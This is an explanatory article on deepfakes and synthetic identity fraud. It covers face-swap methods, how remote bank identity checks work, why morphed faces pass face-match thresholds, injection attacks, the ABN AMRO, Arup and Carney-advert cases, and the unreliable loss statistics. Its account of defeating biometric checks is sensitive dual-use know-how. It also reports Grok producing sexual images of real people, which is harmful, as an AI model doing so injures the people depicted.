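# Deepfakes and Synthetic Identity Fraud: The Ethics, Law and Guidelines on Forged Faces

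## What is a forged face, and what is synthetic identity fraud?

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording, made or altered with AI, that appears to be a genuine record of a person or event. A forged face is a deepfake of a face that its maker passes off as genuine. It may show a real person or someone who doesn't exist. People use forged faces to open bank accounts, to pose as somebody's boss or relative, to sell investments that don't exist and to place people in sexual scenes that never happened. Synthetic identity fraud, which is older than deepfakes, is fraud committed under a made-up identity, usually assembled from a mixture of real and false personal details. The two now overlap, though less than the similar terms suggest.

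### Where the word came from

*deepfake* (2026), an entry on the etymology site Wordorigins, traces the word to the name of a Reddit user in 2017. The "deep" comes from deep learning, a method of training neural networks. The user posted videos that put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. On 11 December the journalist Samantha Cole wrote about the videos for Vice. She thought they were believable at a glance but would fool nobody who looked closely. She was struck that one person had apparently made them with free software, without a special-effects studio.

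Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Cole in early January 2018 that such fakes would stay hard to make and easy to spot for a year or two at most. Cole's follow-up article of 24 January, which already used "deepfake" as an ordinary noun, reported that the prediction had held for barely two months. VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* recounts that Reddit users had meanwhile built FakeApp, which ran the algorithm for people who could not set it up themselves.

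Researchers use the word "deepfake" without agreeing on what it covers. For *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) collected 826 peer-reviewed papers in English from 2017 to May 2025 and used a language model to extract and classify each paper's definition. They checked by hand the 120 papers where the model's reasoning and its answer disagreed. Of the 826 papers, 167 had no clear definition. Of the other 659, 628 (95.3%) described transferring one person's identity onto another, but only 60 (9.1%) covered altering a person who stays recognisably the same, and 39 (5.9%) covered people who do not exist. Some papers fell into more than one category. Deceptive intent appeared in 94.7% of them and harmless uses in 16.7%.

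The 5.9% is probably too low. The appendix lists at least two papers under identity transfer even though their definitions concern AI-generated images in general, with no transfer between people. It also lists there a paper that apparently uses "deepfake" for machine-written text comments. The review is better evidence that usage varies than of the exact proportions.

For fraud, the treatment of invented people is the part that matters. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes deepfakes as synthetic media that convincingly imitate real people. Read strictly, that leaves out a computer-generated portrait on a forged driving licence. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, use a functional test instead: the media must be plausible enough to create a credible false impression about who did what, when or where, and AI must have materially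 helped to make it. The portrait on the licence passes. The broader reading seems the better one here, since a bank that lends money to a nonexistent customer loses it whether or not the customer's face resembles anyone. (The EU AI Act has a legal definition of its own, which settles what its labelling rules reach.)

### The main kinds of forged face

*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides facial deepfakes into four types. In entire face synthesis, a model produces an invented face from random noise. Face swapping puts one person's identity onto an image of someone else and keeps the other person's pose, expression, lighting and background. Face reenactment keeps the identity in an image but applies another person's movements to it, so that the person in a still photograph can be made to turn their head and smile. Attribute editing changes some general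 feature of the face and leaves identity and expression alone.

Swapping and reenactment are easy to confuse because both can produce a video of a real person doing something that person never did. A fraudster who uses a swap on a video call keeps their own head movements, hair and room, but replaces their face with someone else's. Reenactment instead animates a picture of the victim.

Two other kinds of forged face, lip-syncing and face morphs, matter for identity checks and impersonation. Lip-syncing software changes mainly the mouth to fit a new soundtrack, and Gazis and colleagues list it separately from reenactment. A face morph is a single image that blends two people's faces so that it can match both. A morph on a passport is useful to a forger because two people might be able to use the same document.

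The original 2017 videos used an autoencoder, a network in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. As Li and colleagues explain it, the forger trains one shared encoder, E, on pictures of both people, along with a separate decoder for each: D₁ for the person whose face the forger wants to use, and D₂ for the person in the original footage. Training adjusts all three to minimise the difference between the rebuilt pictures and the real ones. The encoder learns to capture what the two sets of pictures share, such as pose and expression, while each decoder learns one person's appearance. The forger then runs a frame of the original footage, x₂, through the encoder and passes the code to D₁ instead of D₂. The output, D₁(E(x₂)), is the first person's face with the second person's expression. The networks work only for that pair, so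 a new pair requires new training.

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, then became the dominant method. A GAN has a generator, G, which turns random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator, D, which estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. Both are trained on the same score, the average of log D(x) over real photographs x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the score by separating real from generated images more accurately. It adjusts the generator to lower the score, which the generator can do only by producing images that the discriminator rates as real. StyleGAN, which Li and colleagues use to illustrate entire face synthesis, is a GAN.

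To train a diffusion model, software adds random noise to a photograph in many small steps until almost nothing of the picture remains. Each step scales the current image by √(1 − β) and adds noise of variance β. A network learns to estimate the noise, which lets it run the process backwards. To make a new face, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. A reference photograph can steer this process towards a particular person's face.

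Li and colleagues credit diffusion with the best realism and identity preservation so far, but it is slower because every step needs another pass through the network. GANs therefore remain common for live face-swapping, according to Romero-Moreno's *The enforced technical mandate*, a law article of July 2026. The speed advantage of GANs is shrinking. *ALADDIN* (2026), a paper from Constructor University and the identity-checking company Sumsub, presents a face-swapper that starts from a multi-step model and learns to do the job in a single step. It matches the best multi-step model with 28 times fewer passes through the network.

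The same paper warns that scores for face-swapping models can be inflated. Researchers usually evaluate a swap with an identity encoder, a network that reduces a face to a numerical summary of whose it is. Some models are trained against the same encoder later used to evaluate them, which raises their scores. Rankings from before this problem was corrected are somewhat less reliable.

### What a forger needs now

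The identity encoder is also why forgers need so few pictures. Early systems had to learn each person separately, but recent ones, according to *ID-Eraser* (2026), extract a compact representation of identity from the source face and inject it while generating the target image, so one trained model works for anyone. SimSwap, one of the methods that Li and colleagues review, uses an existing face-recognition network to extract the identity. Such swappers therefore work from much the same kind of information that face-matching software uses to decide whether a selfie and a passport photograph show the same person.

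Earlier forgers used models that learned one person at a time and needed photographs of that person in many poses, expressions and lighting conditions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) described a man who ordered a fake pornographic video of a woman and supplied 491 photographs of her face, many from her Facebook account, though he may have sent more than the maker needed. The going rate for a fake was about $20.

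In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025), the researchers used an unofficial copy of FaceShifter, a method that needs only one picture of the person being imitated and almost no setup. It took 11 to 12 minutes to process a ten-minute high-definition video, slightly slower than real time. At higher resolutions, its quality was worse than that of DeepFaceLive, for which the researchers had models already trained on each celebrity they imitated. It helped if the impostor already looked like the celebrity, so the researchers chose impostors whose faces a recognition program scored as similar, and used trial and error where the score was misleading.

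Forging a face also takes less skill than it used to. The World Economic Forum's researchers looked at 17 face-swapping tools that people were discussing on darknet forums, the messaging service Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Ten ran in a web browser, and about eleven were marketed as entertainment or creative software. Only five offered genuine real-time swapping, six preserved fine expressions, two had special handling for poor lighting, and none could clone a voice. The desktop real-time tools needed a capable graphics processor.

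These findings come from the tools' own documentation and websites, not hands-on testing, so they may overstate what the tools could do. They are also more than a year and a half old and probably understate what is available now. As of early 2025, a person could make a passable still image or recorded clip with one photograph and a browser, but a convincing live performance required better equipment and some care. Making a forgery is also a separate problem from getting it past a bank's identity check.

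### What synthetic identity fraud is

A group of 12 fraud experts, convened in 2020 by the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, drafted the standard US definition of synthetic identity fraud because companies were classifying the same crime in different ways. The Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 1* dates the definition's release to April 2021. It defines the fraud as the use of combined personal information "to fabricate a person or entity in order to commit a dishonest act" for financial or other gain. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* separates primary elements, such as name, date of birth and Social Security number (a US government identifier for individuals), from supplemental ones that make an identity more believable, such as an address, a phone number or a digital footprint. Neither list includes a face. Companies adopt the definition voluntarily, and it has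 no legal force.

The definition of synthetic identity fraud is wider than most people would expect. It covers someone who invents an identity to escape a bad credit record, or to rent a flat while intending to pay the rent, as well as someone who borrows money and disappears.

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) reports that synthetic identity fraud existed for years before computers and the internet were widely used, and that it was usually committed face to face. The fraudster presumably used their own face and somebody else's paperwork. The fraud is more common in the United States than elsewhere because American institutions rely heavily on fixed details like the Social Security number.

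In the modern version, the fraudster applies for credit in the made-up person's name, and the lender refuses because that person has no credit history. But the application causes a credit bureau to open a file, which then serves as evidence that the person exists. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender, often a high-risk one, approves an application, then repays on time for months or years while the credit limits rise. Finally, in the "bust-out", the fraudster spends up to every limit and disappears.

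In 2013 the US Department of Justice charged 18 people over a synthetic identity fraud scheme that had run for about ten years. The ring had built more than 7,000 synthetic identities, mostly by attaching false details to Social Security numbers that the government had not yet issued, and had used them to obtain over 25,000 credit cards. It kept 1,800 mailing addresses and 80 sham companies, and is known to have stolen more than $200 million. No forged face appears in the Federal Reserve's account of the scheme.

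Pictures did play a modest role in some cases. The same 2019 paper illustrates the crime with "Sam", a fictional 30-year-old copywriter who uses a five-year-old child's Social Security number and whose social media accounts show stock images or photographs of real people. Borrowed photographs can be traced. The reporter who traced the woman in the 491 pictures used a reverse-image search, which finds where a photograph first appeared. That method doesn't work on an invented face, because there is no original to find.

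The Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* explains that AI can also reshuffle stolen details into many more identities, forge payslips and utility bills, and produce video of the supposed applicant. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* adds that AI-generated selfies can now satisfy the checks for opening an account. Both are awareness material and describe no particular case, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of how often it happens.

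### Three cases to keep apart

Frauds that use a face differ in whose face it is and whose details go with it. In impersonation fraud, a criminal copies both a real person's identity and their face, for example by using a stolen passport and a face swap of its owner. The Federal Reserve's 2019 paper calls the equivalent without AI "traditional identity fraud". The real person often suffers directly, so they tend to notice and report the fraud fairly soon.

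A criminal may instead combine real details with an invented face, such as a child's Social Security number with a generated portrait. The Federal Reserve's categories do not fit this case exactly because they do not cover faces. The result is a synthetic identity if the name is false, but traditional identity fraud if the criminal takes over a real person's whole record and changes only the photograph. In both cases, the owner of the details may not find out for years. Lenders bear most of the loss, but credit bureaus generally presume that the first person to establish credit under a number is its rightful holder, so the real holder has to prove otherwise.

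The whole person may also be invented, including the face and personal details. No one's likeness or record is taken, and the loss falls on the lender, or on someone who sends money to a romantic partner or investment adviser who never existed. A bystander can still be harmed, because a fraudster may use a Social Security number that nobody holds yet and that is later assigned to a real person.

| Case | Whose face | Whose details | Who loses |
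|---|---|---|---|
| Real person copied | A real person's | The same person's | The person copied, and the bank or individual whom the impostor deceives |
| Real details, invented face | Nobody's | A real person's, wholly or in part | Mostly the lender; the owner of the details has to clear the record |
| Wholly invented person | Nobody's | Nobody's | The lender or the scam victim; possibly a later holder of the invented number |

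## How does a forged face get past an online identity check?

A bank clerk who opens an account at a counter can hold the passport and look at the person who brought it. In remote identity proofing, the applicant uses a phone to photograph an identity document and then their own face. Software, sometimes with an employee behind it, judges whether the document is genuine and whether the two faces belong to the same person. The bank has to infer from these images whether the person named on the document exists and whether the applicant is that person, and every image comes from a device that the applicant controls.

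In 2025, one man defeated the Dutch bank ABN AMRO's checks dozens of times. The bank also asks existing customers for proof of identity, and its *Providing your ID* lists the steps: log in, scan the document and take a selfie. An existing customer has already logged in, and the bank can compare the document with details it holds. A new applicant has no login or record, so the check depends entirely on the document and the face.

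### From document photo to decision

The check usually begins with a photo of an identity document. This shows that the applicant has a picture of the document, and the bank assumes that the applicant has the document itself. Some apps test this assumption by having the phone read the chip in a passport or identity card. The chip holds the owner's photograph under the issuing state's digital signature, which exposes any change to the picture, and someone who has only a scan of the passport has no chip to read. Where the app doesn't read the chip, a scan may be enough, and scans are easy to get. In a survey for ABN AMRO's *One in four Dutch people think they have nothing worth taking*, 39% of people in the Netherlands kept a copy of their identity document online, as did 47% of those aged 18 to 35. Most of those copies are presumably in private storage, but a third of the respondents reused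 one password for several accounts.

In the document check, software compares the layout, typefaces and visible security features with a template for that type of document. It also tests whether the printed details are consistent, and may look up the document number in a register of lost and stolen documents. A pass shows that the document looks genuine and, if the register was checked, that nobody has reported it missing. The bank still has to assume that the person using it is its owner. A tenant who has emailed a passport scan to a fake landlord, for example, still has the passport and so has no reason to report it missing.

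The bank compares the selfie with the face on the identity document. The selfie alone proves very little, because the bank assumes that the phone's camera just took it, that it shows the applicant, and that nothing altered it on the way.

The liveness check is meant to test those assumptions. In an active check, the applicant follows prompts, such as turning the head, while a passive check analyses the images for signs of paper, a screen or a mask. Passing either check shows that the images behave like those of a live person, but not that the face in them belongs to that person. If a forger using a live face swap turns left when prompted, the swapped face turns left too.

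Face matching then compares the selfie with the photograph on the document. A good score means the two images are more alike than pictures of two different people usually are, assuming both are genuine. Detecting a forged image requires separate software, which has its own error rates.

The bank then combines these results and accepts the applicant, refuses them or passes the case to an employee. It may also consider information unrelated to faces, such as whether the same phone or address appeared in earlier applications. The image checks don't fail independently. A genuine document can pass both the document photo and the document check when someone else is using it, and a good enough forged face can pass the selfie, the liveness check and the face match. A criminal who has both can therefore pass all the image checks.

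### The face-match threshold

Face-matching software gives each pair of images a similarity score. The threshold is the score at which the bank treats the pair as one person. Two error rates describe how well a threshold works:

- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

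Suppose scores run up to 1, photos of two different people score around 0, and an honest applicant's selfie scores 0.7 on average against their own document photo. Honest applicants' scores vary a lot, because people age, grow beards and take selfies in bad light. In one month the bank receives 10,000 honest applications and 200 from impostors who submit a stranger's document with their own unaltered face. All the figures in this table are invented.

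| Threshold | False non-match rate | Honest applicants rejected | False match rate | Impostors accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5% | 50 | 1% | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2% | 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 800 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the number of impostors accepted from two a month to about one every four years, but turns away 750 more honest customers every month. No threshold eliminates both errors. A bank that loses a customer with each false rejection, and loses money only on the occasional impostor, has a reason to choose a threshold near 0.4.

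The false match rate normally comes from comparing pictures of people who are not trying to resemble each other, so it is a poor guide to what happens when someone alters a picture to raise the similarity score. At a false match rate of 0.1%, an impostor with an unaltered face would need about 1,000 stolen documents for each account, or 47,000 for 47 accounts.

*Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a blog post by Brightside, which sells staff training against such scams, describes a Hong Kong case from April 2025 in which police arrested eight members of a fraud ring. The ring had merged a fraudster's face with the photo on each of 21 stolen identity cards and used the cards to make 44 account applications. About 30 succeeded. With unaltered faces and a hypothetical 0.1% chance of success per application, the ring would have had about a 4% chance of opening even one account.

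### Why a blend of two faces passes

A blended face works because the threshold for a match has to allow for ordinary differences between photos of the same person. The software summarizes each face as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow of length 1. In a common design, the score for two faces is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, which is roughly the case for two unrelated people.

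Call the forger's arrow a and the victim's arrow v, and suppose they are exactly at right angles. An even blend of the two points halfway between them:

m = (a + v) / √2

The blend lies 45 degrees from each person's vector, so it scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, against both. Both people therefore match the blend at any threshold in the table, even though they score 0 against each other.

If the forger uses the blended face as the selfie, and it was made from the victim's own document photo, it scores 0.71 against that photo. The average honest applicant in the example scores 0.7. To reject the blend, the bank would have to set the threshold so high that it also refused about half its honest customers.

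The blend may instead be on the document, as when one person applies for a passport with a morphed photo and an accomplice also uses the passport. The accomplice's selfie is then a new picture, which by the same assumption scores 0.7 against the old picture used in the blend. Its score against the blend is about 0.7 × 0.71, or 0.5, which easily passes a threshold of 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank would stop roughly half of such attempts but would also reject 800 honest applicants a month. The liveness check doesn't help, because the accomplice is a live person showing their own face.

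In real software, the list of numbers for a blended picture need not fall exactly halfway between the lists for the two originals, and a clumsy blend leaves visible traces. Still, the geometry explains why a threshold high enough to stop a blend rejects more genuine users than one that stops an ordinary impostor.

Only the office that issues a document can fully prevent morphs, by having an official take the photograph at the counter so that applicants cannot submit a blend. In November 2026 the Dutch government said it would write automatic face comparison at municipal counters into law, according to Security.NL's *Kabinet wil biometrische scan bij uitgifte identiteitsbewijs wettelijk vastleggen* (2026). Some municipalities already use it voluntarily, and Enschede requires it at all its civil-affairs counters, but the Dutch data protection authority had called the lack of an explicit legal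 basis a risk. Comparing the applicant with the photograph should stop a stranger from collecting somebody else's passport, but it would do much less against a morph, because the applicant is one of the two people in the picture.

### Presentation and injection attacks

A criminal could use either presentation or injection to deliver any of these forged pictures, whether a morph (a blend of faces), a face swap or an invented face.

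In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a working camera a fake face, such as a printed photo, a screen playing a video or a mask. Because the fake is a physical object, it can leave evidence in the image. Paper is flat, screens have a visible grid and reflect light, and masks don't move quite like skin. Passive liveness checks developed largely around such evidence.

In an injection attack, the criminal feeds prepared images into the checking system in place of what the camera sees. Because no printed photo or screen is held up to the camera, a check that looks only for paper edges or screen grids can pass the fake. The evidence, if there is any, is in how the image reached the bank: whether it came from a physical camera, and whether the phone or app had been tampered with. A bank that accepts an uploaded file instead of a fresh capture has much the same problem, and the attacker doesn't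 need any technical skill.

So a bank can be strong against one route and open to the other. A supplier's result on printed photos and masks says little about injection, and a bank that trusts only its own app's camera may still accept a good mask. Brightside relays a report by MIT Technology Review that sellers on about two dozen Telegram channels offered stolen biometric data together with software for replacing a camera's feed, and named well-known banks as targets. (Which of these attacks a bank must test for depends on the standards that bind it.)

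### The ABN AMRO case

In April 2024 a Dutch member of parliament had already put questions to the finance minister about this kind of fraud, prompted by a news story with a headline about hackers copying people's faces and plundering their accounts. The minister replied on 24 May, first noting that the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2024), but within a year somebody was doing something similar at ABN AMRO.

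DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* gives the most detailed account of the March 2026 trial hearing. ABN AMRO asked new applicants for photo identification, such as a passport or identity card, and then for a selfie to verify it. The defendant, a Dutch man, got past the comparison with doctored images of his own face. Some of the identity documents he used came from social media. Others came from people who had answered an advert for an Amsterdam flat on Marktplaats, a Dutch site for private sales, and been asked to send a copy of their ID for verification. The housing market was tight, and the request would have looked routine.

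In one Dutch case, manipulated photos had biometric features that the bank's verification system judged to be correct, according to a local report in *2,5 jaar cel voor oplichten bank met deepfake-technologie* (2026) on Drimble, a site that reposts the opening lines of Dutch news stories. This went on for months, according to a De Stentor story in Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026). Criminals used accounts opened this way for bank-helpdesk fraud, among other things. In bank-helpdesk fraud, a caller posing as an employee of the victim's bank persuades the victim to move money. The scheme therefore often harmed both the person whose passport was used to open an account and another person who paid money into it.

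Press accounts are consistent with a blend of two faces, and Brightside states that the man merged his features with the photo on each stolen document. Brightside says public reporting doesn't establish whether he uploaded the pictures to the bank or injected them. It also argues that ABN AMRO's process was strong at matching faces but weak at checking liveness. That is plausible given how often the method worked, but it is an outsider's inference.

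The scheme was discovered through one application that paired a woman's identity document with a selfie showing a man's face. ABN AMRO investigated and found what prosecutors called "extensive fraud". According to Brightside, the blend had passed the software but not the person who looked at it. That may well be right, since the software's score measures similarity and its threshold allows both false matches and false rejections. But the man may also have attached the wrong picture. Either way, the mismatch that exposed him was visible to anyone, and the same check would not have caught a competent blend of two men of similar age.

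A bank could also have looked for the man by comparing the selfies with one another, since they would have been similar if dozens of them contained his features. In the arrow picture, blends of his face with two different victims' faces score 0.5 against each other if he reused one photograph of himself and about 0.35 if he took a new one each time, while strangers score around 0. But comparing every new selfie with all the earlier ones increases the chance of a false match. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a genuine selfie compared with 1,000 earlier ones has a 63% chance of matching at least one by accident (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The bank would need a much stricter threshold for this search, or would have to treat a match only as a reason for an employee to check the selfie.

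At the hearing the defendant denied knowing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself on his computer for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos at home, and that someone else had taken over the computer remotely and generated the images. But investigators had found several of the photographs and documents on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. When asked how the original photographs got onto his phone, he replied, "Maybe via links on Telegram." Prosecutors asked for 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, and €6,240 in compensation for the bank.

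The verdict, due on 31 March, came on 17 June. The Amsterdam court gave the 34-year-old the sentence prosecutors had asked for, according to a story by the public broadcaster NOS carried by Drimble, *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). NOS put the number of accounts at 47, one more than in reports of the hearing, and dated them to 2025. The compensation had grown to just over €13,000, more than twice what prosecutors had sought, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). That is under €300 an account, and it covers what the man owes the bank, not what the helpdesk callers took from their victims.

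He may not have worked alone. On 28 October 2026 police arrested a 38-year-old man from Almere on suspicion of defrauding a bank, forging identity documents, unlawfully obtaining personal data online and money laundering. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* reports that the bank went to the police in May 2025, after an internal investigation found an account opened with a false identity document, and that a co-suspect was sentenced to two and a half years in June. The broadcaster doesn't name the bank, but the sentence and dates match the ABN AMRO case, so it is very probably the same case. Prosecutors say the Almere man used deepfakes too, according to Drimble's *OM verdenkt man van oplichting bank met deepfakes* (2026). The court in Amsterdam has extended his detention by thirty days, and no court has yet ruled on the accusations.

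## What harm do forged faces do, and how well is it measured?

Forged faces trick people and company staff into sending money to someone they trust, and lenders lose money on loans obtained with them. Some people find their own face or passport used in a stranger's scheme, or their face in a sexual picture. People may also stop believing genuine recordings, which harms anyone who relies on one. All of these harms have documented cases, but the totals are much less reliable, because police forces and banks classify fraud by the story the criminal told and seldom record how the criminal made the picture.

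### Adverts with Mark Carney's face

During the Canadian election campaign of spring 2025, Facebook carried adverts for fraudulent investments that looked like reports from the broadcasters CBC and CTV or from the Toronto Sun. *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams* (Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 40 Facebook pages sharing them, even though Facebook's owner, Meta, bans news content from its Canadian platforms. The team's study for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2025) also found seven deepfake videos of Mark Carney, the prime minister, mostly in the style of a CBC or CTV newscast. Other adverts used only a fake news article. The researchers could not establish how many people saw any of the adverts.

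An 86-year-old woman in Sault Ste. Marie told CTV News that in the summer of 2025 she saw an advert in which Carney appeared to say the Bank of Canada would back an investment of C$350. A caller then told her that the money had tripled. Over the next few months she put in everything she had, including C$300,000 borrowed against her flat, and lost about C$900,000. At one point she felt like taking her own life. The OECD's database of AI incidents also lists this loss, as *AI Deepfake Crypto Scam Defrauds Ontario Senior of $900,000* (2026), so a tally that uses both sources could count it twice.

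Two other women told CTV about Carney videos. CP24's *Canadians have already lost $103 million to crypto investment scams this year* (2025) reports that one, from Whitby, lost her savings of C$16,000. CP24's *‘I couldn’t stop crying’* (2026) reports that the other, from Acton, lost C$13,000 on the platform in the video, though its headline puts her loss at C$83,000. The three losses total C$929,000, or just under C$1 million with the headline figure, and one victim lost at least nine-tenths of that.

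The figure that circulates, C$103 million, is about a hundred times larger. Moses, in *Canadians lost $103 million to deepfake crypto scams in 2025*, took it from CTV's reporting, where it is the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's total for all cryptocurrency investment scams from January to mid-July 2025. CTV also reported that most of these frauds involved AI-altered videos, so the relabelling had some basis, but it gave no percentage and didn't explain how "most" was determined. A couple in the same article who lost C$42,600 had seen a fake of the former finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, not of Carney. The true Canadian loss to deepfake adverts is probably well above C$1 million, since few victims call a television station, and below C$103 million. Nobody has published anything that narrows the range.

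### The Arup video call

In January 2024 a finance employee in a Hong Kong office received an email, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Police said everyone else on the call was an impersonation, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The employee set aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers. In May, Fortune (2024) identified the company as the engineering firm Arup. The South China Morning Post reported that Hong Kong police had not seen a fake video conference of this kind before.

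The police concluded that the deepfaked colleagues were prerecorded, although people often retell the case as a live performance. In *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to legislators in June 2024, Hong Kong's security secretary explained that the fraudsters had prepared the conference in advance from public video clips and voice recordings. The employee never interacted with anyone on the screen. The fraudsters gave the instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment orders by instant message. The forgery therefore had to convince the employee only once, without responding to questions, which is much easier than a live face swap. A request that the "finance chief" turn his head would have exposed it.

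In May 2024 a Hong Kong trading company lost nearly HK$4 million after a video call of about half an hour, again with a fake British finance chief. Police believe the footage was altered. Lenders have lost less. In Hong Kong's first detected face-swap case, a ring allegedly used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. The case involved HK$200,000, a thousandth of Arup's loss, and police arrested nine people.

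### People whose face or documents are used

Loss figures are poor at capturing harm to the person a criminal impersonates. Carney lost nothing that a fraud statistic would record. A tenant whose passport scan was used to open one of the ABN AMRO accounts may have lost no money, but still had a bank account in their name that helpdesk fraudsters were using.

The closest official numbers are for identity theft in general. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 31,675 complaints of identity theft in 2025, with losses of $186 million. Of these, 460 complaints, with losses of $1.6 million, mentioned AI. The AI figures are small partly because victims rarely see the selfie that a criminal submitted, so they have no reason to mention AI.

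### Sexual images

The best-known statistic about deepfakes, that 96% are pornographic, comes from a 2019 count by Deeptrace, a company that made detection software. It found 14,678 deepfake videos online. The figure was a fair description of deepfakes two years after the Reddit videos, but it covers only publicly posted videos, leaving out still images, pictures sent privately and selfies submitted to a bank. It also does not measure how many people were victimised, and it is now seven years old.

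Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said that someone had made or shared synthetic sexual images of them. The survey predates the image generator in Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, so the figure is likely to be higher now. The survey also could not count people who were unaware that such images of them existed. Estimates vary a lot even for older kinds of abuse. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) cites three studies of how many people have been photographed or filmed in intimate situations without consent, and their estimates range from 10.7% to 33.2%.

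Grok's public conversations on X let researchers count requests instead of victims. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) collected 51,477 conversations in which users asked Grok for images, and the media could still be retrieved for 50,041. Software flagged 2,643 as sexual requests about a real person that Grok had fulfilled. After checking every flagged conversation by hand, the researchers kept 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of those, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so the images may have been consensual. Without them the figure is 2.94%.

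The 3% figure is more likely to be too low than too high. The researchers checked what the software had flagged but did not report a similar check of the other 47,000 or so conversations, which may include cases it missed. The sample also excludes private requests and 1,436 conversations whose media had disappeared, perhaps in some cases because X had removed an abusive image. The 3% does not contradict the 96%, because it is a share of what people publicly asked a general-purpose tool to make, while the 96% is a share of the finished videos that a company found in 2019.

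Financial losses again leave out most of the harm. Late in 2024, someone emailed crudely altered pornographic pictures to more than a hundred people in Hong Kong and demanded payment. The Hong Kong government's *Regulation of productions involving artificial intelligence technologies*, a reply to legislators that December, records no financial loss. Among complaints to the FBI that mention AI, extortion is the second most common crime, with 1,764 cases, but it accounts for only 0.3% of the money lost.

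### What the official totals count

In 2025 the FBI received just over a million complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them (2.2%) "AI Related", and these accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. That figure doesn't measure losses from deepfakes, because the label means only that the complaint referred to AI. It could cover someone who paid into a fake "AI trading" scheme without seeing a forged face, or someone who thought a chatbot had written the scammer's messages. It also misses victims who believed a forgery and never mentioned AI.

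About $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, compared with $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams. The FBI takes that gap as proof that many victims do not realise AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the gap would look the same if most investment scammers did not use AI. The AI-related figure could be too high or too low, and there is no trend to check it against, because the report's tables for people over 60 show that the bureau did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024.

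UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which compiles data from British banks, reports that criminals stole £1.28 billion in 2025. Of that, £576 million was authorised payment fraud, in which victims are tricked into making the payment. UK Finance divides this fraud into eight scam types, none of them defined by the use of AI. Losses to investment scams, such as the Carney adverts, rose 40% to a record £221.5 million. UK Finance blames fraudulent adverts and social media posts but does not estimate how many contained a forged face. It also warns that many of these scams began before 2025, because victims can take years to realise they have been defrauded.

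By contrast, CEO fraud, the type that Arup suffered, fell in 2025. UK Finance counted 197 cases, the fewest on record, and losses halved to £5.6 million. This is some evidence against the idea that fake executives on video calls are already a mass problem, at least in Britain. But the total is so small that one big case would dominate it. Arup's loss was about £20 million, more than British CEO fraud cost in any year since 2020.

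The British categories also hide forged faces used to open the accounts that receive stolen money. Had the ABN AMRO scheme taken place in Britain, the money that the helpdesk callers obtained would have counted as impersonation of bank staff, and the statistics would not have shown that a forged selfie was used to open the receiving account. UK Finance does count fraud by criminals who apply for cards in other people's names, which cost £16.1 million in 2025, 17% less than the year before, but it does not record how they got past the identity check.

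Hong Kong comes closest to having a separate figure for deepfake fraud, because its police have counted these cases separately since 2023. They recorded three from January to November 2024. One was the Arup case, and another, involving more than HK$360 million, was a ring that used deepfakes in online dating to draw people across Asia into cryptocurrency investments. In the first nine months of 2025, the city's largest single fraud, at HK$145 million, involved a deepfake of the victim's acquaintance, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. That was about 2.6% of all fraud losses in the period. From January to May 2026, the police recorded 11,565 technology crimes, none of them deepfake scams, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026).

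The police can record a deepfake only if somebody recognises one, and a count that moves between zero and three a year cannot show a trend, so that zero does not mean the problem has ended. The category also includes fake voices. The Hong Kong government's *Regulating use of AI-generated synthetic content* reports that the police received 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026 but keep no count of how many involved AI, which they regard as a tool rather than a category of crime.

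| Source | What it counts | Figure | Forged faces separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints that mention AI in any way | 22,364 complaints, $893m (2025) | No |
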